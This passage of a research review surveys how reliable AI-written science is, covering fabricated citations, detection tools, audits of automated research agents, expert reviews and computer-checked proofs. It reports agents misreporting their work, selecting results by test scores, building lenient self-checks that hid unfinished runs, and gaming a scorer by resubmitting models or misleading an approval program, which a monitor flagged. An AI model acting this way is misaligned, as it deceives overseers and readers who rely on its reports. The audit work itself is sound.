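| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2026 | Yes | 3.0% of web addresses |
| OpenAI deep research | 2026 | Yes | 3.5% of web addresses |
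| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 2026 | Yes | 13.3% of web addresses |

The results for the ten models come from *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, which counted a reference as hallucinated if no database record matched it closely. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, searched the web for 75 of these references and found that 8 were real, so the rates of 11.4% and 56.8% are at least slightly too high.

Newer models were not always better in this test. The rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. All ten models did worse when asked for recent and influential papers than when asked for foundational ones.

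The figures for DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 come from Seifi and Seyfi, who asked each model for ten references on each of ten topics in neurological intensive care. They turned off web search and told the models not to invent anything. Two experts checked the references without knowing which model had written them. With only 100 references per model, the difference between GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 was not statistically significant. The result also can't show that GPT-5.3 is worse than GPT-4 was in 2023, because the topics were more specialized and the prompt asked for papers from 2020 or later.

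Tools that retrieve documents before answering can fabricate far fewer references. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, which concerns surgery for a birth defect, all 47 references from the medical search tool OpenEvidence were real, while DeepSeek fabricated 33% of its references and ChatGPT-4o 15%. With a sample of 47, OpenEvidence's true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 6%.

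The last three rows of the table cover links rather than bibliographic references. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether the web addresses in AI answers worked. They classed a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. They call their rates lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, so they may have counted some real pages as invented.

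Deep research agents search the web in many steps and write long reports. Together, the two agents in the study invented 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. But Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent did better than most of the eight models. The study is therefore weak evidence that research agents in general are less reliable.

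Giving models a tool to check their links greatly reduced the share of dead links, from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5-nano used the tool but kept proposing addresses that it had flagged. Rao and colleagues could not classify another 10% to 20% of links automatically, often because a site blocked the program. A working link may also lead to a page that does not support the claim.

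### Misses and false alarms of detection tools

Badalova and Mayr checked 104 references from three documents by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong identifiers, mismatched authors and nonexistent works. They then tested five free tools on the same references.

| Tool | Detection rate | Sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% (32 of 33) | 51% (36 of 71) |
| CheckIfExist | 94% (31 of 33) | 48% (34 of 71) |
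| Hallucinator | 88% (29 of 33) | 39% (28 of 71) |
| HalRef | 73% (24 of 33) | 75% (53 of 71) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% (18 of 33) | 28% (20 of 71) |

HalRef flagged sound references about as often as faulty ones, so its warnings were useless in this test. It might do better on the conference papers its developer designed it for. The sample of three documents is too small to represent every field or reference style, but misread PDF files and missing database records caused problems for several tools.

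RefChecker would still be useful to an author, who could expect about 20 false alarms in a list of 40 references and check them in an afternoon. A publisher would have a much harder task. At the rates in this test, if 27 of 10,000 references were invented, RefChecker would catch about 26 of them but also flag about 5,000 real ones.

Publishers could reduce false alarms by investigating only papers with several suspicious references. In the audit by Sakai and colleagues, 77 papers had at least four unmatched references, and 59 of these contained a reference confirmed to be invented. But this rule would have missed the other 236 affected papers, most of which had only one or two unmatched references.

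Another approach is to compare the references several models suggest before adding one to a paper. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that 95.6% of works cited by at least three models were real. This filter is useful, but it could exclude good papers that few models cite.

Invented references may become harder to detect as they enter databases. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent paper listed in Google Scholar, and more than one published paper had cited it. La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) describes a preliminary study that found 1,655 records crediting academic works to apparently fictitious authors. A database entry is therefore weaker evidence that a paper exists than the paper itself, which authors should open before citing it.

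### What an invented reference says about the rest of a paper

A reader who finds an invented reference may reasonably wonder whether the data are invented too, and some evidence supports this suspicion. Manuscripts that arXiv moderators rejected had more nonexistent references than those they accepted, even though the moderators were not systematically looking for them, which suggests that the rejected manuscripts had other problems. Zhao and colleagues also found that last authors, who are often the senior researchers, had 62% fewer earlier publications on affected arXiv papers than on comparable papers. Inexperienced authors may make other mistakes, though the study did not test this.

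The suspicion is stronger when many references are invented. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a surgical paper in which 18 of 30 checked references were invented. It also describes 11 papers by the same two core authors in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. Topaz and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with a paper mill.

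But 91% of the affected papers in the biomedical audit had only one or two fabricated references, and an otherwise careful author can introduce one late in the process. Topaz became interested in the problem after an AI tool he was using to polish a commentary added an invented reference. He had checked his references but missed it, and a journal editor caught it.

*PNAS* retracted a commentary in July 2026 because most of its dozen or so references could not be traced and it contained an AI-generated figure that broke the journal's rules. According to *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), the commentary's authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed IDs to turn into formatted references and did not check the result, so they may have started with real sources.

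Authors can also copy a false entry from a database without using AI themselves. Sakai and colleagues therefore argue against automatic penalties and point out that conferences accepted the affected papers for their substantive contributions. This is a fair reason not to assume fraud, but acceptance is not strong evidence that the rest of a paper is sound, since the same reviewers missed the invented reference.

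None of these audits tested whether papers with invented references also have more errors in their data or calculations. Such a test would compare them with papers from the same field and year, using checkers who do not know which papers have the invented references. Without such a test, a single invented reference is good evidence that the authors did not check their final list against the sources, but weak evidence about their experiments. An invented reference matters more in a review article, where the cited studies are the evidence.

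## Flaws in papers written by automated research systems

Automated research systems use AI models to go from an idea through experiments to a written paper, and they save their code and logs as they work. Evaluators can use these records to check whether a system ran the experiments its paper describes, which an audit of references can't show. For most human papers, nobody outside the project can check this, because the full output of the experiments is not public. Evaluators have found many discrepancies between the automated systems' papers and their records.

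### From an idea to a finished paper

The best-known system is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in August 2024 and followed with a second version in 2025. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how both versions work. A model proposes research ideas in a chosen area of machine learning, with an experimental plan for each. It searches a database of papers and discards ideas that closely resemble existing work. It writes code, runs the experiments, takes notes on the results and makes plots. It uses the notes and plots to fill in a conference paper template section by section, and searches for literature to cite. An automated reviewer then writes five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

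The two versions differ mainly in how they experiment. The first modifies working code that the user supplies, while the second writes its own starting code and tries many variants in a branching search. The search has four stages: a preliminary investigation, tuning of settings, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. The best variant from each stage becomes the starting point for the next, so the system runs many more experiments than it can report. How it chooses among them affects how far readers can trust the paper.

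Lu and colleagues found that the automated reviewer predicted conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers, was 66% for papers from 2025, the same as for people in a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for people, and rejected fewer of the papers that the conference had accepted. Its approval is therefore weak evidence that a paper is good.

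### An outside test of the first version

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first version of the AI Scientist with GPT-4o to study how to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, programs that suggest films or products. They supplied the starting code and two ideas, and the system added ten more.

The system labeled all 12 ideas as novel, although both of the supplied ideas and several of the others already existed in the literature. Beel and colleagues attribute these mistakes to its reliance on keyword searches. Five of the 12 experiments never ran because of coding errors. With so few experiments, the underlying failure rate could be from about 15% to 72%.

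Some experiments ran but were invalid. One was supposed to compare four settings of a testing method but used the same setting every time. The system also didn't rerun the standard method for comparison, which made its own method appear to perform better than was possible. Four of the seven finished manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. One presented a cut in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as a success for energy efficiency, although memory use had increased and the system had not checked whether the one-second difference was due to chance.

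The built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts but missed their most serious faults. It also rejected four of five human-written papers that a conference had accepted, so its rejections are weak evidence that a paper is bad. It was much harsher than the reviewer that Lu and colleagues describe, perhaps because it used a different model or because the sample was so small.

Each manuscript cost about $6 in model fees and took 3.5 hours of human work. The test used one dataset, one topic and a model from May 2024, so its error rates don't apply to current systems. But later evaluators found some of the same faults in much stronger systems.

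### Four ways to get a misleading result

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, for four failure modes that are harder to notice than a crashed program or a missing section.

| Failure mode | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | Tests its method on datasets where a good score is easy to get |
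| Data leakage | Lets information from the test data into training |
| Metric misuse | Reports the measure that looks best, not the one that fits the goal |
| Post-hoc selection bias | Tries many versions on the test data and reports only the best |

Post-hoc selection, or choosing which result to report after seeing them all, can produce an apparent improvement from luck alone. Suppose a system tries 20 versions of a method, and each would classify 70% of new examples correctly. On a test set of 100 examples, the scores have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The best of the 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 78.5%. A paper that reports only this version shows a gain of 8.5 points that would disappear on new data. With 10,000 test examples, the false gain would be less than one point. It would also be smaller if the versions tended to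 get the same examples right.

The usual way to avoid this is to split the data into three parts. Researchers train on one, use another (the validation data) to choose between versions, and save the test data for a single measurement at the end.

### What the two systems did

Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle so that the systems could not rely on memory. Each example is a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red", determines whether to accept or reject it.

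To test how the systems choose benchmarks, Luo and colleagues had each one pick four of 20 versions of the puzzle, which ranged from very easy to very hard and were listed under meaningless names in random order. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, and did not favor easy versions. The AI Scientist chose fairly evenly across difficulty levels until it was shown the best previous score on each version. The share of its choices from the easiest fifth then rose from 18.0% to 47.1%. This looks like cherry-picking, but the system may have treated high previous scores as a sign of a good benchmark.

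To test for data leakage, 20% or 30% of the test labels were flipped at random. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the test labels. Neither system had seen them, but in five of 20 runs The AI Scientist used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and it scored 97% or more in four of those runs. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of 20 runs. The papers often failed to mention the change, so readers would have thought the scores came from the original test.

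In the metrics experiment, Luo and colleagues gave each system two equally good measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colors. They added errors to the test data that lowered one measure more than the other. Neither system seemed to be picking the more favorable number. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on the order of the instructions. With the shape measure listed first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when that score was the lower one. The AI Scientist usually reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and used measures of its own choice.

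The clearest failure was post-hoc selection, or choosing an experiment by its test score. Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked them from best to worst, and asked each system to choose one per project. They then swapped the test scores so that the best experiment had the worst score and vice versa, but left the training and validation scores unchanged. A system that ignored the test scores, as it should at this point, would have chosen the same experiments both times.

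| Choice in 200 trials | Original test scores | Swapped test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory chose the best experiment | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory chose the worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist chose the best | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist chose the worst | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems let test scores influence their choice, but the effect is much stronger in The AI Scientist. The swapped scores are artificial, since experiments rarely score badly in validation and very well on the test. The result therefore shows that the selection is biased, but it doesn't measure how much this bias inflates the results in a typical paper. Developers could largely prevent the problem by hiding test scores until the system has made its choice.

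Selective reporting can also be a deliberate rule. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes a system whose code enforces several checks for rigor, one of which logs secondary analyses without a statistically significant result but leaves them out of the paper. If a system runs 20 analyses of effects that don't exist, about one will be significant at the 5% level by chance, and readers will see that one without knowing about the other 19.

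### Checking the paper or checking the records

Luo and colleagues then tested how well an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find these flaws. For each failure mode, the auditor judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Failure mode | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% |
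| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

When given only the paper, the auditor did no better than chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair for data leakage, because the systems had produced too few real examples and Luo and colleagues planted the flaw by editing the code and logs, which may leave no trace in the paper. But real leakage is often invisible in a paper too, and the logs also helped detect post-hoc selection, raising the detection rate from 32% to 67%.

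Even with access to the logs and code, the auditor flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 20 of 100 submitted papers had a flaw, the auditor would catch about 16 of them and wrongly flag 24 of the other 80. It would be useful for deciding which papers deserve a closer look, but not for rejecting them automatically. A stronger model would probably do better.

### An audit of five systems

In *ScientistOne* (May 2026), Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues audited 75 papers on the design of computer systems. The papers were written by four existing automated research systems and Google's ScientistOne, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They reran each system's code to check whether it reproduced the paper's score, except on one task where the score depended on the hardware. They also used AI models to judge whether the method in the paper matched the code.

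| System | Score reproduced | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, second version | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

The audit found post-hoc selection in ordinary use. In four of The AI Scientist's seven failures, the paper presented the code from one experiment but reported the score from another. One program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation. Another paper reported a score 4.7% below the real one, so the errors did not always make the results look better.

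AutoResearchClaw's mismatches came from how its developers divided the work. The agent that wrote the paper could not see how the program worked, so it guessed from the experiment's records and made up names for algorithms. ScientistOne has a separate step that checks each claim in a draft against the logs before the paper is finished, but one of its papers still described a search guided by a language model when the code did not use one.

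The comparison favors ScientistOne because its developers designed it around the standard they used for the audit. They also had to adapt the other systems to unfamiliar tasks. The AI Scientist needed so many changes that Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the others on whether the method matched the code.

The programs were often better than the papers about them. Meng and colleagues write that every system matched or beat human experts on all five tasks, but their results show four exceptions among the 25 combinations of system and task. Matching or beating experts in the other 21 is still a strong record.

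### Work never done and numbers in the wrong place

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents, each of which wrote 15 follow-up papers on research directions proposed by scientists. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, compared the 135 papers with the agents' code and logs, and 114 failed its integrity check. Ninety papers did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Only two presented numbers typed into the code as computed results.

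A paper failed if any one item did, and many discrepancies were small. One paper, for example, reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents, including Claude Fable 5, never passed.

An agent can report unfinished work as complete because its check is faulty. Fable 5 left four of its planned experiments out of the script that launched the runs, then built its completeness check from the same script, so the check showed all 41 runs as done. Lee and colleagues examined 64 projects by hand and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them.

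Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 211 reported results from 18 of these papers and traced 158 to the right experiment. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as something else, such as a result for a different method, and 6 did not appear at all. After correcting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are real values that belong to something else in the files.

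This estimate is weaker evidence against fabrication than it seems. To test their software, Alfaqeeh and colleagues made wrong values by slightly changing the last digits of reported numbers, and 88% of these turned up somewhere in the files. Most invented numbers would therefore look like misplaced ones. Some cases of misplacement are convincing, such as a score of 0.9992 that was reported for a paper's new method but belonged to the competing method. Others could be coincidences. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, and the closest match was a program step that took 1.57 seconds.

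The failure rate also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6. Claude Opus 5.5 also ranked OpenAI's agents first, so the original ranking was probably not due to GPT-6 Astra favoring its own developer. The count of 114 failures out of 135 comes from one strict judge, and another could reasonably arrive at a lower count.

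### Copied ideas

A paper can report its experiments accurately and still present someone else's idea as new. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it, without credit. The researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed these cases, and plagiarism detectors missed them.

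With 50 documents, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 38%. The experts knew they were looking for copying, which made them more likely to find it than an ordinary reviewer would be. The study included no human proposals for comparison, some of which would surely also resemble earlier work.

Novelty is hard to verify because it requires showing that something does not exist. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a case in which the second version of The AI Scientist stated that earlier researchers had not tested one part of a method separately. The records contained abstracts of four related papers, but an abstract that doesn't mention a test can't show that nobody ran it. OmniScientist deals with this by rejecting phrases such as "first" and "no prior work", which at least stops it from claiming more than its search can support.

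### What acceptance by reviewers shows

Lu and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's usual threshold, and the organizers said they would very probably have accepted it. Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had planned from the start.

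This is good evidence that an automated system can write a paper that experts find worth presenting at a workshop, but weak evidence about the system's usual output. People picked the most promising results at each stage and checked that the code ran and matched the idea. The workshop also accepted 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, one or none would be accepted about 22% of the time, so the result doesn't show whether they were worse than typical submissions. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

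A paper by another system, Zochi, did get into the main ACL conference in 2025. According to Luo and colleagues, people had to approve Zochi's work at three points. The acceptance is therefore better evidence of the quality AI-assisted research can reach than of what a system produces by itself.

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. The team put all of them up for review rather than selecting the best. Volunteer experts with access to the code and logs wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers. The average rating was 3.17 on a scale where 6 means acceptance, and no reviewer gave more than a 6. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, two averaged a 6. Reviewers rated presentation higher than soundness or contribution.

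Reviewers reported integrity problems, such as unverifiable results, in 39 of the 140 papers. They probably missed some. The papers averaged two reviews each, so if reviewers had always agreed, those 39 papers would have received nearly 80 reports of problems, but they received only 47.

The results also vary with the system and the reviewer. *MLReplicate* (2026) compared six systems, and its automated review accepted ten papers, five by Agent Laboratory and none by the second version of The AI Scientist, which wrote the workshop paper. Google's successor to ScientistOne did far better in September 2026. *ScientistTwo*, by Nam, Yoon and colleagues, reports that the system beat the best human result on 86 of 107 research problems. Its papers passed checks of their scores, methods and references, and two AI reviewers rated them above the average accepted paper at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025.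 Lu and colleagues' figures show that AI reviewers can be much more lenient than people, so the reproduced scores are stronger evidence than the AI reviewers' ratings.

### Do human papers have the same flaws?

Human researchers also pick convenient benchmarks, report the best of many attempts and make mistakes in their tables. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of about 250,000 p-values in psychology, which found at least one inconsistent number in roughly half of the papers. Other studies they cite found that readers can rarely reproduce published AI results from the information provided. An error in an AI-written paper is therefore not by itself a sign that AI does worse research than people do.

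The rates of flawed papers, half in psychology and 114 of 135 among agent papers, are not comparable. The psychology check only tested whether numbers within a paper agreed with each other, so it could not have revealed that a study ran nine repetitions instead of ten. The agents' papers faced a much stricter check against complete records, which many human papers might also fail.

Human reviewers are not a very reliable standard either. In the NeurIPS experiment, two committees reached different decisions on 23% of the papers they both reviewed. Tang and colleagues found that their reviewers' ratings of the same paper differed by two points on average, which they consider normal for the field.

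A fair comparison would need human researchers working on the same problems, automatic logs of everything they run, and auditors who don't know who wrote which paper. None of the audits described here included such a human group. They show that many automated systems have misreported their own work and that the best recent ones misreport much less, but they don't show whether people would have done better.

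## AI research judged by experts and by proof checkers

A paper can match its code and logs exactly and still not answer its research question. An expert usually has to judge whether it does, which is slow and expensive, and experts often disagree. For some research, a computer can do most of the checking by scoring the result on a test or verifying every step of a mathematical proof. In 2026, agents did much better on research that a computer could check than on research that experts had to judge.

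### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a method for training AI models that worked as well as one people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch reports that, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, for example, these models' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2.

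Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. The measured gain made this easy to see without going through the code and logs.

Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Both had already been exposed to the human method (contamination), so their results don't show that they could have invented it. The difference between 15% and 2% is also weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is the better researcher, because it comes from only one task.

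### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided contamination by using research that was not yet public. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked researchers who had written that paper to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables, and how to detect when new data differ from the data such a model was given before.

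Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for model use, additional money for GPUs (the chips that run AI experiments), and full internet access. It had five days, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six.

The agents did all the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented GPU servers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People only fixed a bug in the software around the model, provided things like login details, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft. Of 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

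The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

### Why the authors rejected the papers

The main problem was that the evidence did not support the conclusions. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but tested them on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated, and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

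The agents also committed to one approach too early. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5, without seriously trying the other two on its list. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of money does not explain the weak experiments.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. Each could send drafts to another AI agent that acted as a conference reviewer and never recommended acceptance. The reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts did later, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although they needed better data or a different approach. These changes made the papers harder to read without making the research more convincing. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have led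 to rejection.

Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. The results therefore don't show that AI is already good at judging research and bad only at doing it.

Unlike many of the automated research systems described earlier, these agents did not seem to misreport their experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents dropped the more marketable claims when the results contradicted them. However, the agents overstated negative results by treating a few failed attempts as proof that an approach could not work.

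The reviewers may have been harsher than usual, because they had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. This probably did not change the outcome, because the scores were very low and some faults, such as the length, are not a matter of taste. A more important limitation is that no human researcher faced the same task. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and a newcomer with six days might also have produced a weak paper.

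Two papers are also too few to estimate a failure rate. If agents succeeded on half of such questions, they would still fail two in a row a quarter of the time. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and nearly all the same faults appeared. So the faults don't seem specific to one model, though newer models such as Fable 5.2 might avoid some of them.

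### Research with a score

Agents did much better when they could measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small open models. The behaviors included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

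For each behavior, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and shared the result with the other agents. It could repeat this cycle many times to refine its ideas.

Success was measurable because researchers had already built tests for these behaviors. On each test, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

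$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{result after training} - \text{result before}}{1 - \text{result before}}$$

A model that improves from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each behavior with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. For scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4, so an agent could not do well by neglecting one test.

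The agents never saw the test questions. A separate program scored their methods and disqualified any that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, math or following instructions. On a further test that Chen and colleagues had kept secret from the agents, the top method improved on the untrained model for all ten behaviors. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they improved behavior in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

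The choice of tests mattered a great deal because when agents optimized for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other situations. The methods reduced the bad behavior but did not eliminate it. In two comparisons on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

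Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' best result was selected from roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates it. The comparison is good evidence that agents with quick feedback can beat experts who get none, but it doesn't show that agents have better ideas.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, which suggests that the first idea matters little when feedback is quick. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had no score to guide them, and the early choice of direction largely decided the outcome.

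Agents can also cheat to raise their scores. An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent imitated the format of a test in the training data or tried to mislead the program that approved methods. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The true rate may be higher, since the monitor could have missed some cases.

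In a final experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version it produced scored 65% on the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the agent was optimizing for the simulated conversations themselves, so they were no longer an independent test.

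All these results depend on knowing what to measure. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much safety research involves tasks that are hard to check, so agents' work could look convincing but contain errors that both people and agents miss. Chen and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to problems with existing tests. Success on such problems is therefore weak evidence that agents could find and fix a dangerous behavior that nobody can yet measure.

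### A computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematics allows a stricter check than any benchmark. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question revealed a serious gap, and Wiles took more than a year to publish a correct version.

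Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how, in August 2026, Claude agents wrote a version of the theorem's proof that a computer can check. This task, called formalization, meant rewriting a known argument in a language such as Lean and including every step that a human author would skip. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after getting a shared map of which theorems they had proved and which they still needed. Dozens of agents then finished in 11 days, with about 13 million lines of Lean. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally suggested priorities.

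The agents made plenty of mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma (a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one) because it had reasoned through a case instead of computing it. Another agent found a counterexample. If nobody had noticed, the agents might have wasted time trying to prove the lemma. Lean would not have accepted a proof of it, whereas a wrong number in a research paper stays there until somebody catches it.

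These agents were also more careful about claiming success than those in Epoch's test. When the last piece was done, a colleague asked whether the whole theorem was formalized. An agent replied that it was still waiting for an independent recheck, because the platform had only checked the pieces individually. Over the next two days, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as a single project.

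A correct proof can still be poor work. According to Claude's own assessment, published by Anthropic, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs after an update to a newer version of Lean. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, would not accept the code in this form, much as maintainers in METR's study rejected patches that had passed every test. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization but warns that doing it badly would waste resources and could cause lasting damage.

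### Errors in a 15,000-page human proof

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math published a formalization of an even longer proof, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

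The work also exposed errors in the human literature, because an agent can't formalize an argument that doesn't work. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions. Axiom lists 34 departures from the published proof that were more serious. The largest concerns the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided the faulty argument by taking another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

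This is a rare measurement of how reliable expert human work is when a computer checks every step. The 34 departures affect at most about 7% of the articles, even if each came from a different article. That figure is rough, because some departures may not strictly be errors and agents may have worked around other errors without recording them. A serious error survived in a famous proof for decades, but none of the errors made the classification false.

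### What a proof checker guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms (basic assumptions) in the code. A part of Lean called the kernel checks every step, so this holds whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone understands it.

This guarantee has conditions, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict ways to check them. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones because both may exploit weaknesses in the system.

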